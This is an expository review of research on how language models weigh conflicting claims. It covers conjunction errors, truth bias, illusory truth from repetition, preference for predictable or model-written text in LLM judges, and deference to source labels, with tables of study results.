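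The researchers stated the constraints directly in one condition and rewrote them as 44 laboratory reports in the others. In one version of the reports, the rival answer matched the biologically expected direction in 15 to 21 more reports than the best-supported answer did. To remove this advantage, the researchers reversed both laboratories' reports of selected experiments. If one laboratory had reported a rise and the other a fall, they swapped the two, which changed the biology but kept the laboratories' disagreement.

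The table gives the percentage of 48 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported answer.

| Presentation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90 | 96 |
| Reports, biology favours the rival | 65 | 27 |
| Reports, biology neutral | 77 | 79 |
| Biology favours the rival, plus a request to formalise the problem | 88 | 44 |
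| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85 | 92 |

Claude Opus 5 chose the rival in 71 per cent of cases when biology favoured it and in 2 per cent when biology was neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 found the best-supported answer in 69 per cent of the neutral cases, but never when biology favoured the rival. The difference between the two versions was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol and could be due to chance.

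Choosing the rival answer may not have been a mistake. Someone who trusted the biology might reasonably accept one more inconsistency to avoid more than a dozen surprising results, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that satisfying more constraints is always better science. However, their prompts allowed for only one inconsistent relation, and the rival answer required two, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would have ruled it out.

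The last row of the table suggests that Opus 5 did not simply rank biology above the constraints. The model found the best-supported answer about twice as often with the added sentence, even though that sentence did not reveal which laboratories shared an experiment and the biology stayed the same. Perhaps it relied on its expectations when it had not worked out which reports to compare. But it did fairly well on the neutral reports without any hint, so it could often find the pairs. The researchers saw only final answers, so they could not tell how either model had read the reports.

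The expected biology is also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the expected directions while helping to write the experiments, and nobody validated them independently. The same model later took the test, though in fresh sessions. Still, the experiment resembles a dispute between witnesses in that the model could not look up what had happened and had to reason from conflicting reports. Someone who asks a model to compare two accounts might get a better answer by stating which parts describe the same event.

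### Why added detail cannot make a story more probable

Tom could improve his story by adding that a neighbour's dog startled the pheasant. This explains why the bird flew at the window, and might make him more convincing. But for any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

which can never be more than P(A). If a pheasant strike has a probability of 10 per cent, and a dog would have startled the bird in 60 per cent of such strikes, the longer story has a probability of 6 per cent.

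People often judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken, a former philosophy student and deeply concerned with social justice. Many people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that no Bayesian model can reproduce this error.

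The rule compares a story with a longer version of the same story, given the same evidence, so it doesn't imply that Tom's detailed account is less probable than Ella's short one. Tom's detail can even be a reason to believe there was a pheasant, if people who saw an accident tend to describe it more fully than people who invent one. The claim that there was a pheasant would still be at least as probable as the claim that there was a pheasant and a dog.

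Whether language models commit the fallacy depends heavily on the model and the wording. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev answered the classic problem correctly all 500 times. On an adapted version, which also asked about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent.

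The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev got 54 per cent of the answers wrong. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. It also did worse when the longer statement came first. Jev may have learned the famous example without learning the rule, although Imperatrice and colleagues could not establish this.

General-purpose chat models have done much better. Cho and Koshiyama tested five of them on 50 conjunction problems and found violations in at most 10 per cent, and none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same models did poorly on a test of whether their estimates rose or fell steadily as the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker. The estimates moved the wrong way between 27 and 47 per cent of the time.

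Plausibility can also mislead a model when only part of an answer is plausible. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, had to choose a pair of statements that were both plausible, it often focused on one highly plausible statement and failed to reject the implausible one paired with it. A model might likewise favor a witness's account because it contains one very believable sentence.

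Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a subtler test that does not require the model to compare a story with a longer version of itself. Suppose that a model thinks a source is careful with probability 0.7, that a careful source's claim would be true with probability 0.9, and that a careless source's claim would be true with probability 0.5. It should then believe the claim with probability

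0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers in separate conversations and checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Some questions were about claims with several linked parts, and used invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. On these, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim higher than their other answers implied, as a model that overrates conjunctions would. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it lower, so not all language models make this error.

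This test, like reversing the order of two claims, needs no answer key. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). A user who finds a large gap has reason to distrust at least one of the model's numbers, but a small gap does not show that the numbers are right.

### Truth bias and truth-default theory

A model may have expectations about whether people are honest, as well as about whether what they say is plausible. *Truth bias* is the tendency to judge accounts truthful more often than they are. Researchers usually measure it on a collection in which half the accounts are lies, so calling more than 50 per cent of them truthful indicates a bias.

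The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the human version with *truth-default theory*, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and fact-checking, and describes most information as sufficiently accurate. If 95 per cent of statements are honest, a listener can judge honesty correctly 95 per cent of the time by believing everyone. In a laboratory where half the statements are lies, the same listener will be right only half the time. A truth bias in an experiment can therefore come from a habit that works well elsewhere.

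Assuming that speakers tell the truth is less useful when two accounts contradict each other, because at least one must be false, though its author may be honestly mistaken. The assumption gives no reason to prefer either account, since it supports believing both.

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people judged 59 to 64 per cent of messages truthful and were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Early language models judged 67 to 99 per cent truthful. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, repeated part of this work with eight models and 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. They collected 4,800 judgements using three prompts: a neutral question about whether the writer was lying, a warning that the text might be deceptive, and a statement of the true proportion of fakes. The table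 shows the percentage of reviews that each model judged truthful.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Deception mentioned | Told half are fake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3 | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| o4-mini | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 88.5 |
| *Other models* | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
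| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.0 | 51.5 | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have less truth bias than other models, averaging 59 per cent against 71 per cent. But these averages cover only three pairs of models and leave out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Including those two reverses the order, with 67 per cent for reasoning models and 64 per cent for the others. Within the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model was more biased. Individual models differ so much that the average is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

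The comparison with people is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The reasoning models' average truth bias of 59 per cent is at the bottom of the human range, although the abstract describes it as higher than human benchmarks. Small differences mean little because the human figures come from the earlier experiment, which used other messages as well as hotel reviews.

A model with a low truth bias can still be a poor judge, since random guessing would score 50 per cent. The model o3 judged 67 to 74.5 per cent of the reviews correctly, depending on the prompt. GPT-4.1 recognised 98 per cent of the genuine reviews but only 16 per cent of the fakes. Barkett and colleagues call this pattern sycophantic, but their prompts did not tell the model what the user believed, so a general habit of answering "truthful" explains it just as well.

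### Detecting lies from text

A model that can detect fake hotel reviews may not detect other lies. Researchers have often taken genuine reviews from websites and paid people to write fake ones, so a model might pick up on differences between the two sources instead of deception. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants argued for a given statement, such as that camels store water in their humps, and reported what they really believed. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true.

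With a simple prompt, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-4o-mini labelled most of these arguments truthful and did little better than chance at telling truthful arguments from deceptive ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning biased the smaller models towards "deceptive" instead, most strongly Mistral-7B, without making them much more accurate. The best scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, again showed a bias towards "truthful" under every type of prompt, and accuracy barely improved.

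These results don't fit well with Barkett and colleagues' suggestion that step-by-step reasoning interrupts a default assumption that speakers are honest. If reasoning did this by helping a model weigh the evidence, the small models should have become better at spotting lies as well as more likely to allege them. However, training a model to reason may have different effects from prompting it to reason, and neither experiment isolates the cause. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

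Velutharambath and colleagues hypothesise that plausibility causes the truth bias, because models trained to be helpful treat factually plausible text as honest. They examined the reasons Mistral-7B gave for its mistakes. When it missed a lie in the argument collection, the reason was often that the claims were accurate. Elsewhere, the reasons included an honest tone, emotion or a coherent story. In one set of examples, it credited some writers with accurately explaining that camels store fat in their humps, and others with accurately explaining that camels store water there. It classified all of the writers as honest, although only half were.

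In the camel examples, the model accepted contradictory claims when it saw them separately. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because a model relying on a firm expectation about camels should have doubted one group of claims. The model may instead have responded to how confidently the writers explained themselves. The reasons a model gives for its answer also may not be what produced it. A proper test of the hypothesis would vary how plausible a text is while keeping its author's honesty the same.

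Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that the lies were hard to detect because the writers were trying to persuade. Someone who argues for a view can make it clear and coherent without believing it, so a deceptive argument may look much like a sincere one. This directly challenges the premise that speakers don't shape their stories to fit expectations. However, the participants had little at stake, and lies told under more pressure, such as in a police interview, might be easier to detect.

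## Fluency and repetition

People find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had college students rate the truth of 60 statements in three sessions held two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether or not they were true. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) describe this experiment and look for the same effect in language models.

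Psychologists call the rise in rated truth the *illusory truth effect*, and have replicated it more than 50 times (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021, *Is it all about the feeling?*). *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) reports that a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the effect at about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.50). It adds that the effect is much larger when experimenters do not tell participants how many of the statements are true. People are not told this about the rumours they hear, so the laboratory figure is probably too low for everyday life.

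The usual explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which a person processes a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. If so, other things that make a statement easier to process should also make it more believable. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported this effect for statements whose print contrasted well with the background. But Nadarevic and colleagues, including Reber, say that legibility has a much smaller and less reliable effect than how easily people grasp a statement's meaning.

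A photograph can also make a claim more believable without being evidence for it. In experiments that Newman and colleagues published in 2012, some students judged the claim that a famous person was alive, and others judged the claim that the same person was dead. When the name was unfamiliar, a photograph of the person at work made students more inclined to accept whichever claim they were judging. Short written descriptions of the photographs worked just as well.

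The effect of photographs is fairly small (d = 0.23 on average) and appears only when each person judges some claims with photographs and others without. Even then it may not appear, since Nadarevic and colleagues found no effect in their own experiments. Stump and colleagues cite evidence that repetition, too, raises truth ratings only when people judge repeated and new statements together. Ease seems to matter when one claim is easier to process than the others being judged, which is often the case when someone compares two accounts.

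In one experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues, people who had seen a statement later gave lower truth ratings to a similarly worded statement that conflicted with it. Hearing one account first may therefore make it seem truer and its rival seem less true. Some of this could be reasonable, since an earlier report that conflicts with a claim is a reason to doubt it.

### When familiarity is a good guide

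Relying on familiarity makes sense if true claims tend to be more familiar than false ones. Suppose 100 pairs of contradictory rumours are going round a town, and the true rumour is the more familiar one in 70 pairs. A resident who knows nothing else and always believes the more familiar rumour will be right 70 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that in half of the pairs, someone who benefits from the false rumour repeats it until it becomes the more familiar one. The resident will be wrong about all 50 of those pairs and right about 35 of the other 50, a success rate of 35 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. In a laboratory where the experimenter chooses at random which statements to repeat, choosing the more familiar statement is as accurate as tossing a coin.

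True rumours could be more familiar than false ones because several people saw the same event and described it independently, or because people stopped repeating false rumours once somebody had disproved them. Only the first reason applies to claims that nobody can check, so familiarity is probably a weaker guide to their truth than to the truth of claims in general.

People use better evidence when they have it, but they also keep relying on familiarity. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder that Nadarevic and colleagues describe, fictitious advisers told participants whether each statement was true. Participants knew how often each adviser was right, for example 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the time. They gave weight to the advisers' accuracy, but repetition still raised their ratings by a similar amount.

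### What fluency means for a language model

Researchers use "fluency" for three properties of text that can all affect a model. The most common is how predictable the wording is, which they measure with *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T,

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. If a claim has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

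A claim can be repeated within the prompt, as when a user pastes in five emails blaming the same colleague, or in the training data, which changes the model's parameters before any conversation begins. A claim can also be fluent, meaning easy for the model to predict, without being repeated. "My aunt sold her bicycle on Tuesday" is predictable English even if the sentence has never appeared in training. Repetition can make a claim more fluent, because a model can usually predict the second copy of a sentence much better than the first.

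None of these properties requires a model to have a feeling of ease. The feeling may matter in people. Stump and colleagues falsely told some participants that hidden images might be influencing their mood, and these participants showed a smaller illusory truth effect, which suggests that people rely less on a feeling when they can attribute it to something else. For a language model, extra copies of a claim in the prompt change the input from which it computes its answer, and extra copies in the training data change its parameters. Either change can alter the answer even if no step in the computation measures how easy the claim was to read.

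A model that has to choose between claims A and B predicts a letter, not the text of either claim, so it doesn't automatically choose the claim with the more predictable text. Researchers have to test whether it favours that claim's letter.

Repetition in training can produce what *CogBias* (2026) calls "knowledge illusions", in which models are highly confident about false information they have often seen. But repetition does not always have this effect. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* found that models given a neutral prompt accepted only 8 to 24 per cent of the popular psychological myths tested, while people accepted 51 to 63 per cent.

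Repetition in a prompt may also have weaker effects than repetition in training. *Believe It or Not* tried to implant each false fact by filling a prompt with 20 exchanges that took it for granted. This worked less well than fine-tuning on documents that asserted the fact, especially when the fact was egregiously false. It also worked less well than a single instruction selected from many candidates. The texts differed in more than the number of repetitions, so this is only indirect evidence about repetition.

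### The illusory truth effect in GPT-3

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of the illusory truth effect on a language model that Bouleimen and colleagues know of. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and collected ratings from 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant first rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were) on a six-point scale. They then rated 32 statements, half of which they had already seen, for the same qualities.

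GPT-3 kept no memory from one prompt to the next, so exposure in a separate prompt could not have affected it. The researchers therefore began the second prompt with a list of the statements the model had already rated and the ratings it had given. They compared each statement's average rating when new, r, with its average rating after exposure, r′, using the equation

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5).

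The offset is the rise for a statement in the middle of the scale. The tilt shows whether the rise is larger or smaller for statements that already seemed true.

When a truth rating followed a different kind of rating, the offset was 0.26 points for people (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.54 for GPT-3 (0.22 to 0.95), so the GPT-3 estimate was much less certain. GPT-3's tilt was −0.18, so a statement it first rated 2 would gain about 0.8 points, and one it first rated 5 would gain about 0.3. Exposure did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment for either people or GPT-3, so the effect was specific to truth.

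The effect disappeared for both groups when they had already rated the same statement for truth. Stump and colleagues mention other research in which people showed no effect ten minutes after judging whether statements were true. For GPT-3, the effect may have disappeared simply because the prompt contained its earlier truth rating, which it could repeat.

GPT-3 also got some facts wrong. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0. Errors like this are a good reason not to assume that newer models respond to repetition the same way.

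### Repetition in a simulated news feed

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer, small models on the same 100 statements. They asked each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds, one after another. Each feed contained four posts, and the model could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared only once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

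If repetition raises truth ratings more than other ratings, the result looks like the illusory truth effect. If it raises all of them, the *mere exposure effect*, in which familiar things receive higher ratings in general, describes it better. The table shows how many points higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones, based on about 336,000 ratings.

| Quality rated | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
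|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma showed an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

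Gemma clearly gave repeated statements higher truth ratings, but the evidence that repetition affected truth in particular is less firm, because it depends on the analysis. When the researchers fitted an equation like Griffin's, Gemma's offset was about the same for truth (0.87) as for importance (0.88). This result can differ from the table because the offset describes a statement with a neutral rating, while the table averages over all the statements.

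Whether repetition raises only truth ratings or other ratings too may not matter much to someone who wants to know which of two claims is true. Gemma and Qwen both rated a statement as truer by about one point after seeing it five times. Even if Qwen would also have rated the statement as more important, that would not make its truth rating more trustworthy.

The experiment can't show how much of the rise came from repetition itself. It compared five exposures with none, so a single exposure might have had the same effect. The models had also responded to the repeated statement in each feed, and a model that had shared it approvingly might then have rated it as true for consistency with that response. The surrounding posts accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves.

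Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that a model's training, not its size, determines how susceptible it is. But four models from different developers, differing in both training and size, are too few to separate these explanations. The experiment also didn't ask a model to choose between two contradictory claims after repeating one of them. A rise of one point could easily decide that choice if the claims were otherwise equally believable, but might have no effect if one were much more plausible.

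### Do model judges prefer predictable text?

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and much of the evidence about predictable wording comes from studies of these judges. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 significantly favoured its own answers. They also found that models gave higher scores than human judges did to answers with low perplexity, meaning answers whose wording the model found predictable, regardless of whether the model had written them. A judge might therefore favour its own answers because it finds their wording predictable.

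Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether predictability could also explain why judges often favour answers in English. They gave seven models questions from a multiple-choice test in 15 languages, pairing each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and told the models to ignore the language. Most judges still tended to favour the English answer when the question was in English.

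Comparing the perplexities of two short answers is difficult, since a correct answer might have high perplexity just because the model would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the judge answer each question freely, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both candidate answers in the judge's style. They calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the substance of the answer.

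When one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, chose between English and Chinese answers, the reported correlation between its preference for an answer and that answer's relative perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so it tended to prefer the more predictable answer. Squaring the correlation shows that, in a simple linear model, perplexity accounts for only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference.

To see whether language mattered beyond predictability, the researchers compared two equations. One predicted the judge's preference y from the difference in log perplexity alone, and the other added a term for each language:

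y = β₀ + β₁ Δppl + γ_language.

The language terms improved the predictions, most of all for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. Unfamiliar wording therefore does not fully explain the preference for English.

The correlation could understate or overstate the influence of predictable wording. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in their perplexity measurements may have made perplexity seem less important and language more important. But the questions had known answers. A model that has learned the correct answer will probably assign it a higher probability and also choose it, which would produce a correlation even if predictable wording had no influence. The figure is therefore particularly hard to apply to unverifiable claims, where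 the model has not learned which answer is correct.

### A shared preference for text written by models

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. They usually chose the model's description. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model choosing, while people chose them only 36 per cent of the time.

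Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these choices to find out whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. Five models had each written descriptions, and the same five had judged them all. If y_ij is the share of choices in which judge j picked the text by model i over the human text, then

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j].

Here μ is a baseline, a_i measures how attractive model i's writing is to all judges, and b_j measures how much judge j tends to favor text written by models. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own writing.

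Across the three kinds of description, γ was about 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1 to 5. It was at least as high in 17 of 120 arrangements that randomly changed which judge counted as the author's own model. Żatuchin estimated that the design would have detected a premium of 5 points 97 per cent of the time, so a large preference for a model's own writing is unlikely here, though a small one is still possible.

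This result counts slightly against the idea that judges prefer whatever they find most predictable. A model's own text should be especially predictable to it, so each model might be expected to favour its own descriptions. But every choice was between a model's text and a person's. If all five models found any model's text much more predictable than the human text, further differences in predictability may have had little effect on their choices. Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, so the reanalysis cannot test this explanation. The models' descriptions may also have been more persuasive to other models for reasons unrelated to predictability.

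The five models are also old; the newest is from 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that whether models share one taste bears on that business. But the analysis uses public data, and its reconstructed results match the published ones.

A preference for familiar wording can easily be confused with a preference for familiar answers. For a different dataset, Tan and colleagues gave models questions with two background passages, one retrieved from a search and one written by a model. Żatuchin applied the same equation to their results and found a preference of about 15 points for passages the judging model had written itself. But a model's own passage usually contains the answer the model would have given anyway, so it may have chosen the passage for its content. *AI-AI Bias* largely avoids this problem because it compared two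 descriptions of the same item.

These results are a reason for caution when one party to a dispute has used a chatbot to write their account and the other hasn't, although none of the models had to decide which of two people was telling the truth. A model might prefer the chatbot-written account for its wording even if both accounts contain the same amount of evidence.

### How much predictable wording explains

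*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate. Models from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, but a large Qwen model could judge an answer written by a small Qwen model. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from judges in other families.

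Answers from a judge's own family were also more predictable to that judge. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for these answers and −1.38 for others, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a statistical model that already accounted for answer quality and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

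This does not show that predictable wording causes 61 per cent of the family preference. Coefficients in this kind of model can change when researchers add a variable that is not the cause. Something else, such as a way of organising an answer that one family has learned to favour, could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to be chosen. Also, 61 per cent of a 6.7-point preference is only about 4 points.

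The coefficient for predictability itself was 0.144 in log-odds for each standard deviation of advantage. If a judge would otherwise support two answers equally, a one-standard-deviation advantage goes with about 53.6 per cent support for the more predictable one. The true association may be stronger, because the researchers counted a pair as a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's choice, which happened often.

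Some preferences cannot come from wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), LLM judges scored identical text differently depending on whether a label attributed it to them or to another model. Apart from the label, the text was equally predictable in both cases.

Predictable wording therefore seems to explain a modest part of what models prefer. It could decide between two otherwise evenly matched accounts, but on these figures it would rarely outweigh a clear difference in plausibility or evidence. Even this estimate relies on correlations, mostly from judgements of answer quality. Awuni and colleagues point out that a proper test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed. For contradictory claims, researchers could write each account in a predictable and an awkward style without changing its content, then check whether the model's choice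 changes with the style.

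## The reputation of the source

A county council announces that a footbridge will close in March, and an anonymous poster on a local forum insists that it will close in May. Neither offers any evidence beyond their own word. Most people would believe the council, and a language model probably would too.

*Source credibility* is how believable a claim seems because of who made it. It differs from *reliability*, which is how often a source is right, and from the quality of the evidence a source offers. For example, a council may be careless about dates, and an anonymous account may post a scan of a signed closure order. A model that ignored the scan because the account was anonymous would be letting credibility override better evidence.

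### When should a model defer?

Deferring to a source is rational when its name carries information about the truth that the rest of the prompt lacks. If T is the claim, e the other evidence in the prompt and s the name of the source, the name matters when

P(T | e, s) ≠ P(T | e).

When nobody can check the claims, the evidence usually does little to decide between them, so the source's reputation can matter a great deal. Suppose a council and another source give different dates for a bridge closure. The council decides when the bridge closes, which is a good reason to expect it to know the date. If both sources post the same signed order and disagree about what it means, who they are matters less, because the model can read the order itself.

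Bias from a source's reputation is harder to detect than bias from the order of two claims, because swapping the sources' labels can rightly change the answer. To show that a label has too much influence, researchers need a question to which the label is irrelevant, or two labels that mean the same thing.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets, although the name should matter little when a model can read both stories in full.

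Some of the preferences that Khan and colleagues found followed expertise. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 per cent of its comparisons if the papers were about health, but only 19 per cent if they were about computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its name and 53 per cent under its X handle. Models also often responded differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, which convey the same information.

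A model may have a reason to trust an online handle less than a name, since impersonators can register similar handles. But when a prompt gives a name, the model also has only the user's word that the claim came from that person.

### Invented people and invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models use source labels when the models know nothing about the facts or the sources. They invented 373 people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one attribute at a time to create 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, two tables list the same height, profession and eye colour for Sarah Kim but different dates of birth, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987.

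Each table named a source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a private person. The researchers invented these too, including the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, and made usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505 from random words and digits.

As with Li and colleagues' invented biographies, no model could have learned the answers in training. An invented newspaper also has no record of accuracy and no known politics, so a model can judge it only by what it has learned about newspapers in general. The labels therefore test the reputation of a type of source rather than that of any real outlet. The researchers also checked that the altered facts were about as plausible as the originals. Without source labels, models chose the altered version 48.7 to 53.6 per cent of the time.

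The 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each had to answer A or B, and saw every pair in both orders. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of the labels as

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

If naming the registry raises the probability of its answer from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference is 15 percentage points.

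Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

These preferences varied in size. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency by 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user. For this model, whether a table had a named source seems to have mattered much more than whether that source was official.

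Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The newspaper preference disappeared when the researchers presented the same figures as article IDs, so large numbers alone did not explain it. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

The ranking is partly reasonable, because a civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to know someone's date of birth. But the tables also covered eye colour and political affiliation, on which a registry has less obvious authority. The published preferences are averages over all the attributes, so they don't show whether models deferred more to the registry on attributes it was likely to know.

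Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking as a standard. They point out that private interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although he was an individual and *Pravda* an institution.

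### Two reports, or one report printed twice

The ranking was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against a claim from social media, also shown in a table. They varied how many users made the claim and how many times the social media table appeared. The last column shows the change in average preference from the baseline, in which one user's table appeared once.

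| Social media claim | Users | Copies of the table | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| The same user's table, printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| A separate, identical table for each user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

Models still preferred the government's claim when the social media claim appeared once, but all 13 switched to the social media claim when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. Repeating a table had about five times the effect of adding a second user's name.

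Whether a switch is a mistake depends on how the second report came about. Suppose a registry is right about birthdays 90 per cent of the time, a social media user is right 60 per cent of the time, and a mistaken source is equally likely to name any of 100 wrong dates. If one user contradicts the registry, the registry is six times as likely to be right as the user.

If a second user finds out independently and names the same date as the first, this multiplies the odds for that date by

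0.6 / (0.4/100) = 150,

because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. The users' date is now 25 times as likely as the registry's, and a model would be right to switch. If the second user merely copied the first, the multiplier is 1 and the registry is still ahead by 6 to 1. Even a 50 per cent chance of copying reduces the multiplier to about 1.6, which leaves the registry ahead by nearly 4 to 1.

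Schuster and colleagues varied the number of named users and the number of copies, but not whether the second user had learned the claim independently. Printing the same user's table twice adds no evidence, so the models were wrong to switch in that test. When two users each had a table, switching might have been reasonable if the models treated the users as independent. But the models did not switch when the same two users made the claim in a single shared table. A shared table could suggest that the users had conferred, but repetition is a simpler explanation for the switching, because the models also switched when one user's table was printed twice.

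This resembles the illusory truth effect in people, although the copies were still in the model's context when it answered. The tests also required the model to answer without step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons first might notice the duplicate.

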